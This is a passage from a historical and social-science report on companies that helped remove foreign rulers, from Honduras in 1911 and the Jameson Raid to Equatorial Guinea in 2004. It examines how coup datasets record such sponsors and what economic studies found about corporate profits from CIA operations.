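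Utah Digital Newspapers reported from the talks that Bonilla had withdrawn as a candidate for provisional president. The delegates were considering six names and repeatedly asked Dawson which he preferred. On 3 March he named Francisco Bertrand. Dawson (1911), in *The Special Commissioner to the Secretary of State*, reported the next day that Dávila had accepted and that he and his vice president would probably resign. Honduras's congress accepted the vice president's resignation by 14 March, according to McCreery, and Dávila resigned on 28 March. His exit is hard to classify because he resigned after a lost battle and a foreign-run negotiation. Bonilla won the election that October and took office in February 1912.

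Bonilla may have waited a year partly because of a 1907 agreement in which the five Central American states promised not to recognise governments that came to power by revolution. The United States had indicated that it would do the same. An interim president and an election gave Bonilla a government that Washington could recognise, which neither Zemurray nor Christmas could have given him.

The delegates also agreed that the new government would pay the debts of "the Government and of the Revolution". The minutes do not list the revolution's creditors, but Zemurray must have been among the largest. According to Kinzer, Bonilla later let Zemurray raise a $500,000 loan in Honduras's name to repay himself for what he said the rebellion had cost. If so, Honduran taxpayers eventually paid for the rebellion.

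Washington treated the plotters mildly. American authorities arrested the *Hornet*'s master and owner in April for breaking the neutrality laws, according to *The Honduras Revolution* (1911), a cable report in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*. A few days later Taft had the charges against Bonilla dropped. Secretary of State Knox insisted in *The Secretary of State to the American Minister* (1911) that the charges against American citizens would stand, and in the same message asked whether the new Honduran government still meant to buy the *Hornet*. Kinzer says the prosecutor soon dropped the case against Christmas as well.

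Zemurray started a war without his government's support, and probably against its wishes, but his government was involved in ending it. He got the president he wanted, though Washington did not get its loan treaty.

### The war against Lobengula

The British South Africa Company had its own army, whereas Zemurray had to hire one. Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate, founded the company in 1889 under a royal charter modelled on the East India Company's, and became prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony the next year. The company's claims north of the Limpopo river began with a mining concession from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, whose kingdom lay in the west of modern Zimbabwe.

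In July 1893 a Ndebele force raided Shona villages around Fort Victoria, a company settlement that depended on Shona labour. Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator, ordered the raiders to leave, and his men opened fire on some who were slow to go. Jameson then recruited volunteers for an invasion, promising each a farm of about 6,000 acres, gold claims and a share of the captured cattle. The company was short of cash, and this arrangement let it pay its soldiers largely with Lobengula's property if they won.

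About 700 company volunteers set out in October with several Maxim guns, an early type of machine gun. Lobengula's army was many times larger. The Ndebele attacked the invaders' wagon camps on 25 October and 1 November, and the machine guns killed large numbers of them. The company's men occupied Lobengula's capital, Bulawayo, on 4 November, after he had fled north. In December, a 37-man patrol pursuing him met more than 3,000 warriors near the Shangani river, and 34 of the patrol died. Lobengula died early in 1894, probably of smallpox.

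The company abolished the Ndebele monarchy and governed the country itself, so it did not need a replacement ruler like Mir Jafar. It also did not need anyone at Lobengula's court to betray him.

Ministers in London had hoped to avoid the war, but Sir Henry Loch, the Crown's high commissioner in southern Africa, sent a separate column of imperial police from the south, along with soldiers of Khama, a Tswana king. Loch wanted the Crown to have a say in what happened afterwards. The company's men reached Bulawayo first, which greatly strengthened Rhodes's claim to the country, and in 1894 London accepted company rule there. This is close to a case of a company removing a ruler by itself, but the company had a royal charter, and British police were on the southern border.

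### The Jameson Raid

Two years later Rhodes and Jameson tried something similar against Paul Kruger, president of the Transvaal. Kruger's republic had the world's richest goldfield and some 60,000 foreigners, mostly British, who had come to work on it. They paid heavy taxes and could not vote until they had lived there for years. Rhodes had large mining interests in Johannesburg and wanted the Transvaal to join a federation under the British flag. He later said he had feared the foreigners would overthrow Kruger without him and set up a republic hostile to Britain.

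The plan relied on people inside the country. The foreigners would rise in Johannesburg and seize the government's armoury in Pretoria, and Jameson would then ride in from the border to "restore order". But the Reform Committee, the prominent Johannesburg residents who were supposed to lead the rising, could not agree on what kind of government should replace Kruger's, and some of them told Jameson to wait.

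Jameson went anyway. On 28 December 1895 he telegraphed Rhodes that he would leave the next evening "unless I hear definitely to the contrary". The message was delayed until the morning of the 29th, when it arrived with another saying he was leaving that night. By the time anyone could answer, Jameson's men had cut the telegraph wires to Cape Town. They were also supposed to cut the line to Pretoria, but cut a fence by mistake, so Kruger's government learned of the invasion almost at once.

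Jameson had around 600 men, about 400 of them company police, with at least eight Maxim guns and a few field guns. The people of Johannesburg did not rise up to support him. Boer riflemen blocked the road at Krugersdorp, followed him through the night and surrounded him at Doornkop, where he surrendered on 2 January 1896. Eighteen raiders and four Boers died. The machine guns had been decisive against the Ndebele, who attacked across open ground, but were much less useful against men with good rifles who stayed behind cover.

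When Joseph Chamberlain, Britain's colonial secretary, heard that Jameson might invade, he said "if this succeeds it will ruin me" and hurried to London to stop it. He ordered the governor of the Cape to repudiate Jameson and warned Rhodes that the company could lose its charter. A British court later sentenced Jameson to fifteen months in prison.

Historians still disagree about how much Chamberlain knew beforehand. In the autumn of 1895 he had transferred to the company the strip of borderland from which Jameson started, officially so that it could protect a railway. A parliamentary inquiry cleared him in 1897, but its verdict is less reliable because it never saw several of the telegrams that Rhodes's agents in London had sent to the Cape about their conversations with him. Sir Graham Bower, a British official at the Cape, also took the blame for failing to warn his superiors about the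 plan, although he had told them.

There is fairly strong evidence that Chamberlain expected an uprising in Johannesburg and was willing to have company troops nearby when it happened. He can hardly have approved an invasion without an uprising, because Jameson decided on that only at the last moment. Chamberlain's anger on 30 December is therefore consistent with his earlier helpfulness. He was probably prepared to take advantage of an uprising, but not to defend a company that had invaded a neighbouring state without one.

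### The plot against Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea is a small, oil-rich country on the west coast of Africa, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled it since he overthrew his uncle in 1979. In March 2004 Simon Mann, a former British officer who had worked for private military companies in the 1990s, tried to replace Obiang with Severo Moto, an opposition politician living in exile in Spain. Private investors financed the plot, apparently hoping to profit from the country's oil, but no oil company is known to have ordered it. The plot is therefore more a test of what private money can do than an example of a company removing a ruler.

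Mann's men were mostly former soldiers recruited in South Africa. An advance party under Nick du Toit, a South African arms dealer, had set up businesses in Malabo, the capital, as cover. On 7 March a Boeing 727 carrying more than 60 men landed in Harare to collect weapons that Mann had ordered from Zimbabwe's state arms manufacturer. South African intelligence had warned Zimbabwe about the plot, and the Zimbabweans arrested Mann and everyone on the aircraft. Police in Malabo arrested du Toit's group soon afterwards.

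Zemurray had hidden his rifles on an island off the Gulf coast, while Mann tried to buy his from a government. Mann's plan depended on officials in at least two African countries not noticing or not minding. South Africa had also made mercenary work a crime in 1998. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty under that law in January 2005 to helping pay for a helicopter, which he said he had believed was for an air ambulance business.

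No one has shown that the British government sponsored the plot, but Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, admitted in November 2004 that his department had received reports in late January of a possible coup. Equatorial Guinea accused Spain of supporting the plot, which Spain denied.

### What made the difference?

| | Honduras, 1911 | Ndebele kingdom, 1893 | Transvaal, 1895–96 | Equatorial Guinea, 2004 |
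|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Christmas's recruits and Bonilla's partisans | About 700 company volunteers; Crown police and Khama's men in a separate column | About 600 company police and volunteers | More than 60 former soldiers, plus an advance party |
| Money | Zemurray | The company, which promised land and cattle | Rhodes and his business associates | Private investors |
| Successor | Bonilla, after an interim president | None; the company took over | Not agreed | Severo Moto |
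| Home government | Seized the ship, then mediated | Joined the war and accepted company rule | Disowned the raid | Britain had heard reports; South Africa helped to stop it |
| Result | President resigned | King fled and died | Raiders surrendered | Arrests before arrival |

Insiders mattered a great deal in Honduras, where Bonilla was a former president with followers across the country. The Transvaal plan failed because insiders there did not act. But the company that overthrew Lobengula did so without insiders, because it intended to govern by conquest. A company needs local allies mainly when it wants to leave a working government in place, and most modern companies would want that, since few want to run a country.

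Companies seem to have needed their home government's tolerance less to win the fighting than to keep what they won. Jameson lost because the Boers surrounded him within four days, not because London opposed him. In Honduras, the United States could probably have undone the rebellion at any point after La Ceiba, but chose to manage it. London could likewise have refused to let the company keep Lobengula's kingdom. A company that wins without its government still needs that government to accept the result. In the Equatorial Guinea plot, other governments along the route could also stop the plotters.

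The target's weakness best explains which attempts succeeded. Dávila was bankrupt and had few allies abroad, and his congress opposed him over the treaty. The Ndebele had no effective defence against machine guns. Kruger had thousands of armed citizens who could mobilise in a few days, and six hundred men could not beat them without a revolt in Johannesburg. The 2004 plot doesn't test this explanation, because the plotters never reached Obiang's soldiers.

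Two successes in four attempts do not mean that such plots work half the time. These cases are famous because they ended in a conquest, a battle or a trial. An attempt that collapsed when the money ran out or a general refused to take part would have left few records. Zemurray helped finance a failed invasion of Honduras in 1908, which would probably be even more obscure if he had not succeeded three years later. Successes can also be missing from the list if a company paid the right officers and nobody found evidence of the payments.

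## How do datasets record these removals?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies help to bring down rulers. Measuring that would require a list of all the rulers who fell, including the obscure ones, and how each one fell. The closest thing to such a list is Archigos, a dataset of national leaders by Goemans and colleagues. They included whoever actually held power, so they list Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic even for 1938 to 1942, when he was not formally president.

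Their article covered 188 countries up to 2004. Version 4.1 of the dataset continues to the end of 2015, and its notes on individual cases run to almost 900 pages, according to the *Archigos* home page. peacesciencer's *Archigos* (2023), an abridged copy for users of the statistical language R, has 3,409 rows, each giving a leader's dates, the manner of entry and exit, and a further code with more detail about the exit. Researchers run their statistics on the codes, but only the notes can mention a company.

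### The rule on foreign removal

In Archigos, a coup by domestic forces counts as an irregular exit, not a foreign removal, even if another state arranged it. Besides Allende, Goemans and colleagues cite Mohammad Mossadeq, the prime minister of Iran. He fell in August 1953 to a coup that the CIA and British intelligence had planned with Iranian officers.

Mossadeq's fall belongs with the company cases because of oil. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, got most of its crude from Iran and ran the world's largest refinery there, at Abadan, under a concession that was supposed to last until 1993. Iran nationalised the industry in the spring of 1951, just as Mossadeq took office, and the company lost all of it. The British government was both the company's home government and its majority shareholder, so the distinction between what the company wanted and what Britain wanted is less meaningful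 here than the one between United Fruit and Washington.

Archigos treats a leader's entry into office the same way as the exit. It does not count a new leader as imposed by a foreign state if that state only supported the candidate or tried indirectly to influence the choice. Castillo Armas had lived on a CIA allowance of $3,000 a week, but he became head of Guatemala's government by joining a junta of Guatemalan officers, so he would probably not count as imposed under this rule.

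### Codes that note foreign help

For leaders who lost office after 1918, Archigos divides irregular exits more finely. Six codes cover removal by popular protest, domestic rebels or the country's own military, each with or without foreign support. Three more cover the threat or use of foreign force, assassination by someone acting without support, and power struggles inside a military regime that leave the regime in place. The last code is a residual group of 13 leaders, eight removed by domestic actors and five by foreign actors.

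The dataset does record hidden sponsors, but only in its finer code. A coup that Washington arranged and one with no outside involvement are both irregular exits, but they can receive different finer codes. Those codes don't separate companies from governments, because the labels refer to "foreign support" without specifying whose. If a coder decided that an American banana grower's money qualified, the code wouldn't show whether the support came from the company or the American government.

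*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how long leaders last after taking power irregularly, uses Archigos codes to count coups between 1945 and 2015. It includes only exits in which the military or other government actors removed the leader "without Foreign Support". This may be sensible for studying domestic coups, but it excludes Mossadeq's fall if, as seems likely, his exit has a foreign-support code. A coup that a company paid for, with no foreign government behind it, could still be counted and appear entirely domestic.

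### Five rulers, coded

The table shows how the rule applies to the rulers most relevant to this report. Entries marked "inferred" are derived from the published rule, not copied from the codes in version 4.1.

| Ruler | Main category | Finer code | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siraj-ud-Daulah, Bengal, 1757 | None | None | Outside the period, which begins in 1875 |
| Miguel Dávila, Honduras, 1911 | Irregular | None; the finer codes begin after 1918 | Inferred |
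| Mohammad Mossadeq, Iran, 1953 | Irregular | Military, with foreign support | Category from Goemans and colleagues; finer code inferred |
| Jacobo Árbenz, Guatemala, 1954 | Irregular | Military, with foreign support | Both inferred |
| Salvador Allende, Chile, 1973 | Irregular | Military; foreign support uncertain | Category from Goemans and colleagues; finer code inferred |

Siraj-ud-Daulah would be hard to code even if Archigos went back to 1757, because it covers independent states and Bengal was formally a province of the Mughal Empire. If a coder included him anyway, whether his removal counted as foreign would depend on whether the East India Company was a state. If it was only a business, his exit would be irregular, carried out by his own commanders with help from abroad. Phillips and Sharman's term "company-state" describes the problem well but does not settle how to code the case.

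Dávila's exit could plausibly be coded as regular, irregular or a foreign removal. A constituent assembly had elected him in 1908, according to the University of Central Arkansas, and he resigned, which looks regular. But he resigned because rebels had beaten his army, and Goemans and colleagues describe most irregular exits as the result of force or the threat of it. His exit could also count as a foreign removal, since he resigned after the American mediator had picked a provisional president, as OnWar.com's *Uprising in Honduras 1911* recounts. But the Americans stopped the fighting after he had asked them to step in, and they did not drive him out, so "irregular" fits best.

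His successor, Francisco Bertrand, might be coded differently, because an American envoy picked him by name, which is closer to imposition than supporting a candidate would be. A researcher could then find an irregular exit followed by a foreign-imposed entry, and conclude that the United States had installed a president after a local revolt. That would be accurate but incomplete, because neither code shows that Zemurray paid for the revolt. Goemans and colleagues planned to add finer codes for the 148 leaders who lost office irregularly before 1919. Even with those, the best available label would be "rebels, with foreign support", which would not show that the support came from Zemurray, whose ship the US Navy had seized.

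Mossadeq's main category is debatable, because the Shah had signed a decree dismissing him and the coup's supporters could say that he had lost office lawfully. Coding his removal as "irregular" seems right, since it took tanks to enforce the decree. The finer code could be either military removal or popular protest, because paid crowds also took part, but it was the army that finally forced him out.

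Árbenz's removal is easy to place in a main category but hard to assign a finer code. His own officers forced him out, which suggests the military code, but Castillo Armas's men had crossed the border, which suggests the rebel code. If Gleijeses is right that the officers gave way because they feared an American invasion, the code for the threat of foreign force fits too. A coder has to choose one, which means siding with some historians over others. The military code seems the best of the three because the rebels never defeated the army and the chief of staff took over when Árbenz resigned.

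Allende died during the coup, reportedly by his own hand. Archigos groups suicide with illness under natural death, but it does not classify Allende's case that way, probably because the field describes how a leader lost office and the armed forces were already removing him. By contrast, the Brazilian president Getúlio Vargas was still in office when he shot himself during a political crisis in August 1954, so his suicide ended his rule.

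The more detailed code for Allende's removal depends on what counts as foreign support. The Church Committee's staff found no evidence of direct American involvement in the 1973 coup, which suggests "without" foreign support. But the staff also documented millions of dollars for his opponents and years of contact with Chilean officers, which a coder could reasonably read as "with" foreign support. ITT's role doesn't affect either reading.

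### Where other datasets draw the line

The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, publishes a list of coups from 1946 to 2015. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) defines a coup as a forceful seizure of power by a faction within the country's own elite. It excludes cases where invading foreign forces removed the government or gave crucial support, and lists those eight cases separately, including Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003. Another separate list has fourteen governments that rebels overthrew. Guatemala in 1954, Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 are on neither of these separate lists. If the dataset includes Árbenz's fall in Guatemala at all, it must therefore treat it as a domestic coup.

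The separate lists include one later event from these cases. Marshall and Marshall list Castillo Armas under assassinations because he was killed in July 1957, three years after he took power with the support of the CIA and United Fruit.

Their definition produces odd results for Guatemala. A coup counts as successful only if the new executive holds effective authority for at least a month, and Colonel Díaz, who took over from Árbenz, lasted two days. When nobody clearly led a successful coup, the coders enter the new ruler as its leader, so they could list someone who took no part in forcing Árbenz to resign. The dataset has no field for whoever financed the coup.

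Even open foreign help is hard to classify consistently. Marshall and Marshall count the fall of the Taliban in 2001 as a foreign ouster because American forces gave crucial support to Afghan rebels. They count Gaddafi's fall in 2011 as the work of rebels, though NATO warplanes backed the rebels and disabled the convoy in which he was escaping. Both decisions are defensible. Coders will have even more trouble classifying secret help, such as a covert bank transfer.

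The CIA funds the Political Instability Task Force, which sponsored Marshall and Marshall's work and also supported Archigos. The agency arranged some of these coups and then helped pay for lists that class them as domestic, which is awkward but doesn't show that anyone distorted the categories. The Archigos article credits other funders, names Allende and Mossadeq, and sets out codes for foreign support. Marshall and Marshall's notes also mention foreign backers, including American support for an earlier coup in Panama and South African support for one in Lesotho in 1986.

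The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, goes a little further by recording whether foreign governments took part, but not which ones. The Center explained this publicly after Spanish-language media falsely reported that the project had documented more than 300 coup attempts involving the United States. The February 2026 release has 1,161 events and 29 variables, according to the Center, and the variables cover who started each coup and what happened to the deposed leader. The project includes conspiracies and failed attempts as well as successful coups, so it could in principle include a case like the 2004 plot against President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea. Archigos cannot record that plot because Obiang never left office.

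Researchers who study foreign-imposed regime change select cases by who sponsored the removal. Alexander Downes counts leaders removed by another government, including those it removed secretly through local forces. His list includes Mossadeq and Árbenz. Lindsey O'Rourke counts American attempts during the Cold War, successful or not, and finds 64 covert ones, including Iran, Guatemala and Chile, and six open ones. The same removal can be "foreign" in these lists and "irregular" in Archigos, even when the sources agree on the facts. Both scholars define the sponsor as a government, so Zemurray's expedition could enter such data only through what the American government did about it.

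### The dataset that mentions a trading company

One recent dataset can record a company's role, but only in installing a ruler. Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Codebook*, describe the Leader Survival Data, which covers political leaders since 1789. One variable records how each leader reached office. One possible answer is appointment by a foreign power or "any non-domestic organization", and the two examples given are a trading company and a United Nations mission. Coders can select several answers. In a second version of the variable, they must choose the most important one, and the option reads only "appointed by a foreign power".

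Coders have no such option for how a leader leaves office. They can attribute a removal to domestic actors or to a foreign state, and a trading company is neither. If the data went back to 1757, a coder could record that a company had helped put Mir Jafar on the throne, but not that it had helped remove his predecessor.

Lobengula's fall in 1893 lies within the period, and the dataset counts kingdoms, chiefdoms and even companies as territories with their own leaders. The British South Africa Company's volunteers drove him from his capital. A coder could still choose "foreign state", because Crown police had joined the war and the company held a royal charter, but that code would attribute the war to the British government, whose ministers had hoped to avoid it.

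The mismatch is probably an accident. Chatterton and colleagues took their instructions on exit from the Archigos codebook, while their question about entry has a different and longer list of answers. The exit instructions cover cases where "someone" is seen as orchestrating a coup through domestic forces, and "someone" could be a company. Under that wording, a coder who was certain that a company had organised a coup would still have to record it as irregular.

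### Why leave the sponsors out?

The main reason is reliability. Two people who read the same sources about a coup should code it the same way. They usually can when the question is who arrested the president, but they often differ over who was behind it. The Cline Center dropped several variables from its data because its coders did not agree on them often enough, and it requires at least two sources for every event. Goemans and colleagues similarly decline to judge an assassin's "real" intention.

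The article cites Allende among leaders whom another country is "perceived or known" to have removed through a domestic coup. Many people believe this happened to him, but the Senate staff could not establish it. If Archigos coded removals by sponsor, its coders would have had to decide whether another country removed Allende, and everyone using the data would have relied on their decision, often without noticing.

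A dataset of hidden sponsors would also depend on which governments have opened their records. Much of what we know about Guatemala comes from files that the CIA released decades later, and congressional investigators exposed much of the Chilean story. Few governments have revealed as much about their covert action, so the dataset would contain many American operations and far fewer by states that keep their archives closed. Codes would also change as files appeared, so a study from 1980 and one from 2020 could disagree about who sponsored a coup in 1954, even though the physical facts of a coup are much less likely to be revised.

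Limiting the data to those facts makes it possible to find patterns across thousands of leaders. Of the leaders whom domestic forces removed irregularly, only about a fifth escaped punishment in the following year, and 43 per cent went into exile. Leaders who had come to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. That might matter to a company thinking of replacing a ruler, but it does not prove that one coup causes the next, because countries with weak institutions tend to have both irregular entries and irregular exits.

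### What companies disappear into

All of this is a good defence of the main category, but a weaker reason for leaving companies out of the finer codes, where Archigos coders already have to judge foreign support. Payments to a rebel leader are no harder to detect when they come from a fruit company than when they come from a neighbouring government. They may be easier to detect, since companies get sued, go bankrupt and have their papers leaked. More likely, the authors left companies out because they were interested in states.

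Researchers cannot use these datasets to answer basic questions about companies, such as how many irregular exits a company helped fund, or whether such removals became rarer after the chartered companies declined. They also cannot test whether rulers who fell with a company's help were more likely to be punished than others, though Archigos has data on punishment.

Combining datasets helps less than it might seem to, because their compilers borrow from one another. Marshall and Marshall compiled their list from Keesing's, a digest of world news, then checked it against several others, including an early version of Archigos. The Cline Center took 47 of its newest events from Colpus, another coup dataset. *Sourcing and bias in the study of coups*, an essay on the Middle East, criticises the whole field for relying on international news sources such as Keesing's and the New York Times, and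 argues that each new dataset repeats the faults of the earlier ones. The criticism applies especially to secret sponsors, whose part in a coup is seldom reported at the time. The problem was worse in Guatemala, where United Fruit's publicity campaign was helping to bring in the foreign correspondents.

Some newer datasets record more about the people involved. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced Colpus in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* because, they argued, no global dataset recorded who coup-makers were and what they wanted. Colpus is an improvement for studying officers and politicians. But a company that finances a coup is usually not one of the coup-makers, and knowing what the coup-makers wanted does not show who paid them.

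### Adding a variable for companies

A researcher could fix much of this without changing the main Archigos category. Allende's exit would stay irregular, and a second table would list any company with a documented part in it. For each company, the coder would mark four roles as "documented", "disputed" or "not shown": persuading the home government, paying insiders, helping to plan, and supplying force. The coder could mark a company "only profited" if it gained from the removal and there was no evidence that it played any of these roles.

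Three rules would keep the coding manageable:

- Code what the company did, and leave out whether it worked. Schlesinger and Kinzer disagree with Cullather about how much United Fruit's lobbying mattered, but nobody needs to resolve that to record that its lobbyist brought the CIA a rebellion to support in 1952.
- Count only acts aimed at a ruler in office. Money spent to stop a candidate goes into a separate entry for that election.
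- Date the evidence. Each mark carries the year of the source that supports it, and older versions of the table stay available.

Here is how Dávila and Allende would look.

| Role | Dávila, 1911: Zemurray's Cuyamel Fruit | Allende, 1973: ITT |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded its home government | Not shown | Documented if the 18-point plan dates from 1971; the White House refused |
| Paid insiders | Documented: money for Bonilla's rebellion | Disputed: support for *El Mercurio*, amount unknown |
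| Helped to plan | Documented: hired Christmas and hid the weapons | Not shown |
| Supplied force | Documented: a ship, rifles and mercenaries | Not shown |
| Only profited | No | No |

Archigos would probably put both presidents in the same category, although the two columns have almost nothing in common. ITT's best-known act, spending $350,000 against Allende in 1970, is missing from its column because he was not yet president. It would go in the entry for that election, where paying and planning would both be marked "documented". Keeping the entries separate helps readers avoid treating the company's well-documented campaign of 1970 as evidence about 1973.

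ITT's coding depends on the date of the evidence. In 1971, a coder would have marked every role in the election entry "not shown". Jack Anderson's columns of March 1972 would have changed the mark for persuading, and the Senate staff report of 1975 would have settled the mark for paying. The evidence on a coup from the past few years may be as incomplete as the evidence on ITT was in 1971, so "not shown" can never be read as "no".

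State-owned companies would need a separate note. If the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company lobbied the British government to act against Mossadeq, it was lobbying its majority shareholder, and it is debatable whether that belongs in the "persuading" category. The simplest solution is to record the home government's share in each company and let researchers decide whether to include the case.

Coders should not add up the marks, because the total would count a telephone call to the CIA the same as a ship full of rifles.

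The bigger difficulty is finding cases to compare. A table of companies that acted against rulers cannot show how often companies act, because it leaves out those that had a grievance and did nothing, or complained without effect. Mexico's president Lázaro Cárdenas seized the property of foreign oil companies in 1938, and they protested loudly. He left office on schedule in 1940, a regular exit. To estimate how dangerous it is for a ruler to cross a large company, a researcher would have to start from a list of expropriations rather than coups, so that leaders like Cárdenas are coded too.

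## Did company interests drive covert removals, and did companies profit?

Datasets that leave out companies cannot show how often a company's interests led to a ruler's removal. Economists have instead studied how share prices and American exports changed around covert operations, and their results suggest that companies often profited. The evidence on what caused the operations points mostly to security motives rather than company influence, though less clearly than some scholars suggest.

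### Share prices and secret approvals

When a government secretly approves a coup that could restore a company's property, the company's shares become more valuable, but only people who know the secret have a reason to buy them. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, tested whether share prices rose anyway. They looked for CIA attempts to change a government that had expropriated a publicly traded company, and included only those whose planning documents had since become public. Five countries qualified: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile.

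They listed 22 dates for these countries. On most of them, a head of government, a ministry or an intelligence chief approved or called off an operation, or officials set aside at least $1 million for one. Another is the day in January 1961 when Congo's first prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, was secretly killed. His death was not announced for almost a month. Lumumba had opposed the secession of Katanga, the province where the Belgian company Union Minière mined copper.

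The study covers 18 companies. Dube and colleagues measured each company's exposure by dividing the value of the property it had lost by its total market value. They then estimated how its shares would normally have moved each day, given the movement of the whole market and three other standard factors. The difference between the actual and estimated movement is the "abnormal return", which they added up over four days, starting on the day of the approval.

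By the study's figures, United Fruit had lost Guatemalan property worth 14.8 per cent of its market value. As an illustration, if its shares had risen from $50 before the CIA's director approved a coup to $51.70 four days later, the rise would be 3.4 per cent. If the market's movements alone would have produced a rise of 1 per cent, the abnormal return would be 2.4 per cent. Dividing that by 0.148 gives about 16 per cent, the gain for a hypothetical company that had lost everything it owned to the Guatemalan government. The study's actual estimate for Guatemala is 16.5 per cent.

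Across all five countries, such a fully exposed company gained 9.4 per cent after four days and 13.4 per cent after sixteen. Real companies had lost much less than everything, with an average exposure of 17.9 per cent, so their typical gain was about 1.6 per cent in four days. Dube and colleagues led with a figure of that size in a 2009 draft, but with 9 per cent in the published abstract, a figure that is easy to mistake for what shareholders earned.

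The returns below are for a fully exposed company. An asterisk marks estimates too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| Country | Companies and their exposure | Four days after an approval | First day of the new government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | United Fruit, 14.8% | +16.5% | +22.7% |
| Iran | Anglo-Iranian Oil, 31.0% | +7.4% | +7.0%* |
| Congo | Union Minière, 33.8% | +22.7% | +8.7%* |
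| Chile | Six, from Bethlehem Steel (2.6%) to Anaconda (66.7%) | +1.7%* | +6.1% |
| Cuba | Eleven, from Continental Can (1.1%) to American Sugar Refining (94.5%) | −1.4%* | −5.5%, after the invasion failed |

In Cuba's case, the plans may have been so well known that an approval wasn't news to traders. American newspapers reported so much about the coming Bay of Pigs invasion that President Kennedy complained Castro didn't need spies. Traders may also have expected the operation to fail.

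The weak result for Chile matters more here because ITT is one of the six companies. Only 4.2 per cent of ITT's market value was at stake, so it would have gained less than a tenth of one per cent from each authorisation. The choice of dates may also have weakened the result. Three of the four Chilean events counted as authorisations are grants by the 40 Committee. The Senate's investigators reported that the committee's money in those years went to Allende's political opponents, and they found no evidence that it paid for a coup.

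### How solid is the result?

With only 22 events, a few lucky days could produce a high average, so Dube and colleagues also counted the events with returns above the usual median and found 18. If approvals had no effect, each event would have a 50% chance of being above the median, and the chance of 18 or more would be about 2 in 1,000. When they moved all the dates forwards or backwards by five to forty days, the effect disappeared. Shares in similar companies from the same industries did not react to the approvals.

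The best evidence comes from operations that officials called off. The shares of a fully exposed company fell by 11.7 per cent within four days of a cancellation. General optimism about a company can't explain why its shares would fall just after officials met in secret and cancelled the operation.

Two of the four dates for Guatemala are open to question, though. Dube and colleagues date the approval of the 1952 plan to 18 August, but Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's director, signed the order on 9 September. They date the final approval of the 1954 operation to 19 April, but the State Department presented United Fruit's compensation claim the next day, so investors may have been reacting to the claim. When they left out every day on which the New York Times mentioned both a country and its leader, the estimate for Guatemala fell only to 13.7 per cent. That makes it less likely that news of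 the claim explains the result, although an article about the claim need not have named Árbenz.

Their value for United Fruit's lost property, $78 million, also looks high. It is about five times the $15.9 million the company claimed for its land at Tiquisate. The government took more land later, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A lower value would raise the 16.5 per cent gain for a fully exposed company but leave United Fruit's own gain of 2.4 per cent unchanged, so 2.4 per cent is the safer figure to quote. On a market value of $531 million, it comes to about $13 million in four days, not far short of the company's claim for Tiquisate.

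### Who knew?

Somebody who knew about the plans probably traded on them, or told people who did. Trading in the companies' shares increased after approvals even in Chile and Cuba, where prices hardly moved. But Dube and colleagues could not identify the buyers. The information could have come from the companies, or officials could have passed it to friends on Wall Street without the companies' knowledge.

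United Fruit had many connections to the US government. John Cabot, the assistant secretary of state who gave Guatemala's ambassador a formal note about the company's land in 1953, was the younger brother of Thomas Cabot, who had once run the company. Nobody has shown that either brother leaked anything, but a company with such connections might have learned of a secret operation it had not asked for.

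### What the coup itself was worth

In the four countries where the operation succeeded, a fully exposed company gained 11.8 per cent on the new government's first day. Dube and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the total gain to the earlier approvals, so anyone who looked only at share prices on the day of a coup would miss most of its value to the company.

These totals are shakier than the four-day results. For Guatemala, the authors used the gain over 13 days after an approval, 20.1 per cent, and counted it twice, because officials had approved operations three times and cancelled one. They then multiplied by the rise on the new government's first day:

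1.201 × 1.201 × 1.227 = 1.77

That is a gain of 77 per cent for a fully exposed company. But the 13-day estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, and the first-day rise followed a steep fall. Between 19 June 1954, the study's start date for the invasion, and the end of 28 June, such a company lost 10.3 per cent overall. Replacing the first-day rise with that loss, which is also imprecisely estimated, reduces the total gain to 29 per cent.

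The paper attributes the fall in the share price to the first junta after Árbenz, which did not support giving the land back. The paper's own dates make this unlikely, because Árbenz resigned on 27 June and the shares rose the next day. Investors may have been worried that the invasion was failing.

### Did American exporters gain too?

Companies that had not lost property might also have gained. In *Commercial Imperialism?*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) asked whether countries bought more American goods when the CIA had installed their leader or was secretly keeping that leader in power. They classified 166 countries by whether they were under this kind of CIA influence in each year from 1947 to 1989. Chile, for example, counts as under CIA influence from 1964 to 1970 and from 1973 to 1988, but not in 1971 and 1972, when Allende was president. They counted 51 of the countries as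 under CIA influence for at least one year.

"Commercial Imperialism? Political Influence and Trade during the Cold War" compares each country's trade in years of CIA influence with its trade in other years, allowing for worldwide trends, income, changes of leader and trading costs. Imports from the United States were about 29 per cent higher under CIA influence, though for an average country this was a rise from only 0.20 to 0.26 per cent of national income. Total imports did not rise, so American goods were replacing goods from elsewhere. Exports to the United States did not rise either.

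The buyers were probably governments, since the increase in imports from the United States was close to zero where the state accounted for little of the economy and largest where it accounted for a lot. Imports rose most in industries where American producers were least competitive, which is the opposite of what economists would expect from freer trade. More American aid could explain at most 16 per cent of the increase. Imports from other Western countries did not rise in the same way, as they might have if a pro-Western leader had bought more from the West in general.

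This is good evidence that influence brought sales, but it is only partly about removals. In about 60 per cent of the cases, each covering one country in one year, the CIA was supporting a leader it had not installed. Berger and colleagues found similar effects whether or not the CIA had installed the leader. When they compared only changes from one year to the next, they found an increase of 8.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. They expected this method to understate the effect, because an intervention that begins in October has little time to change that year's trade.

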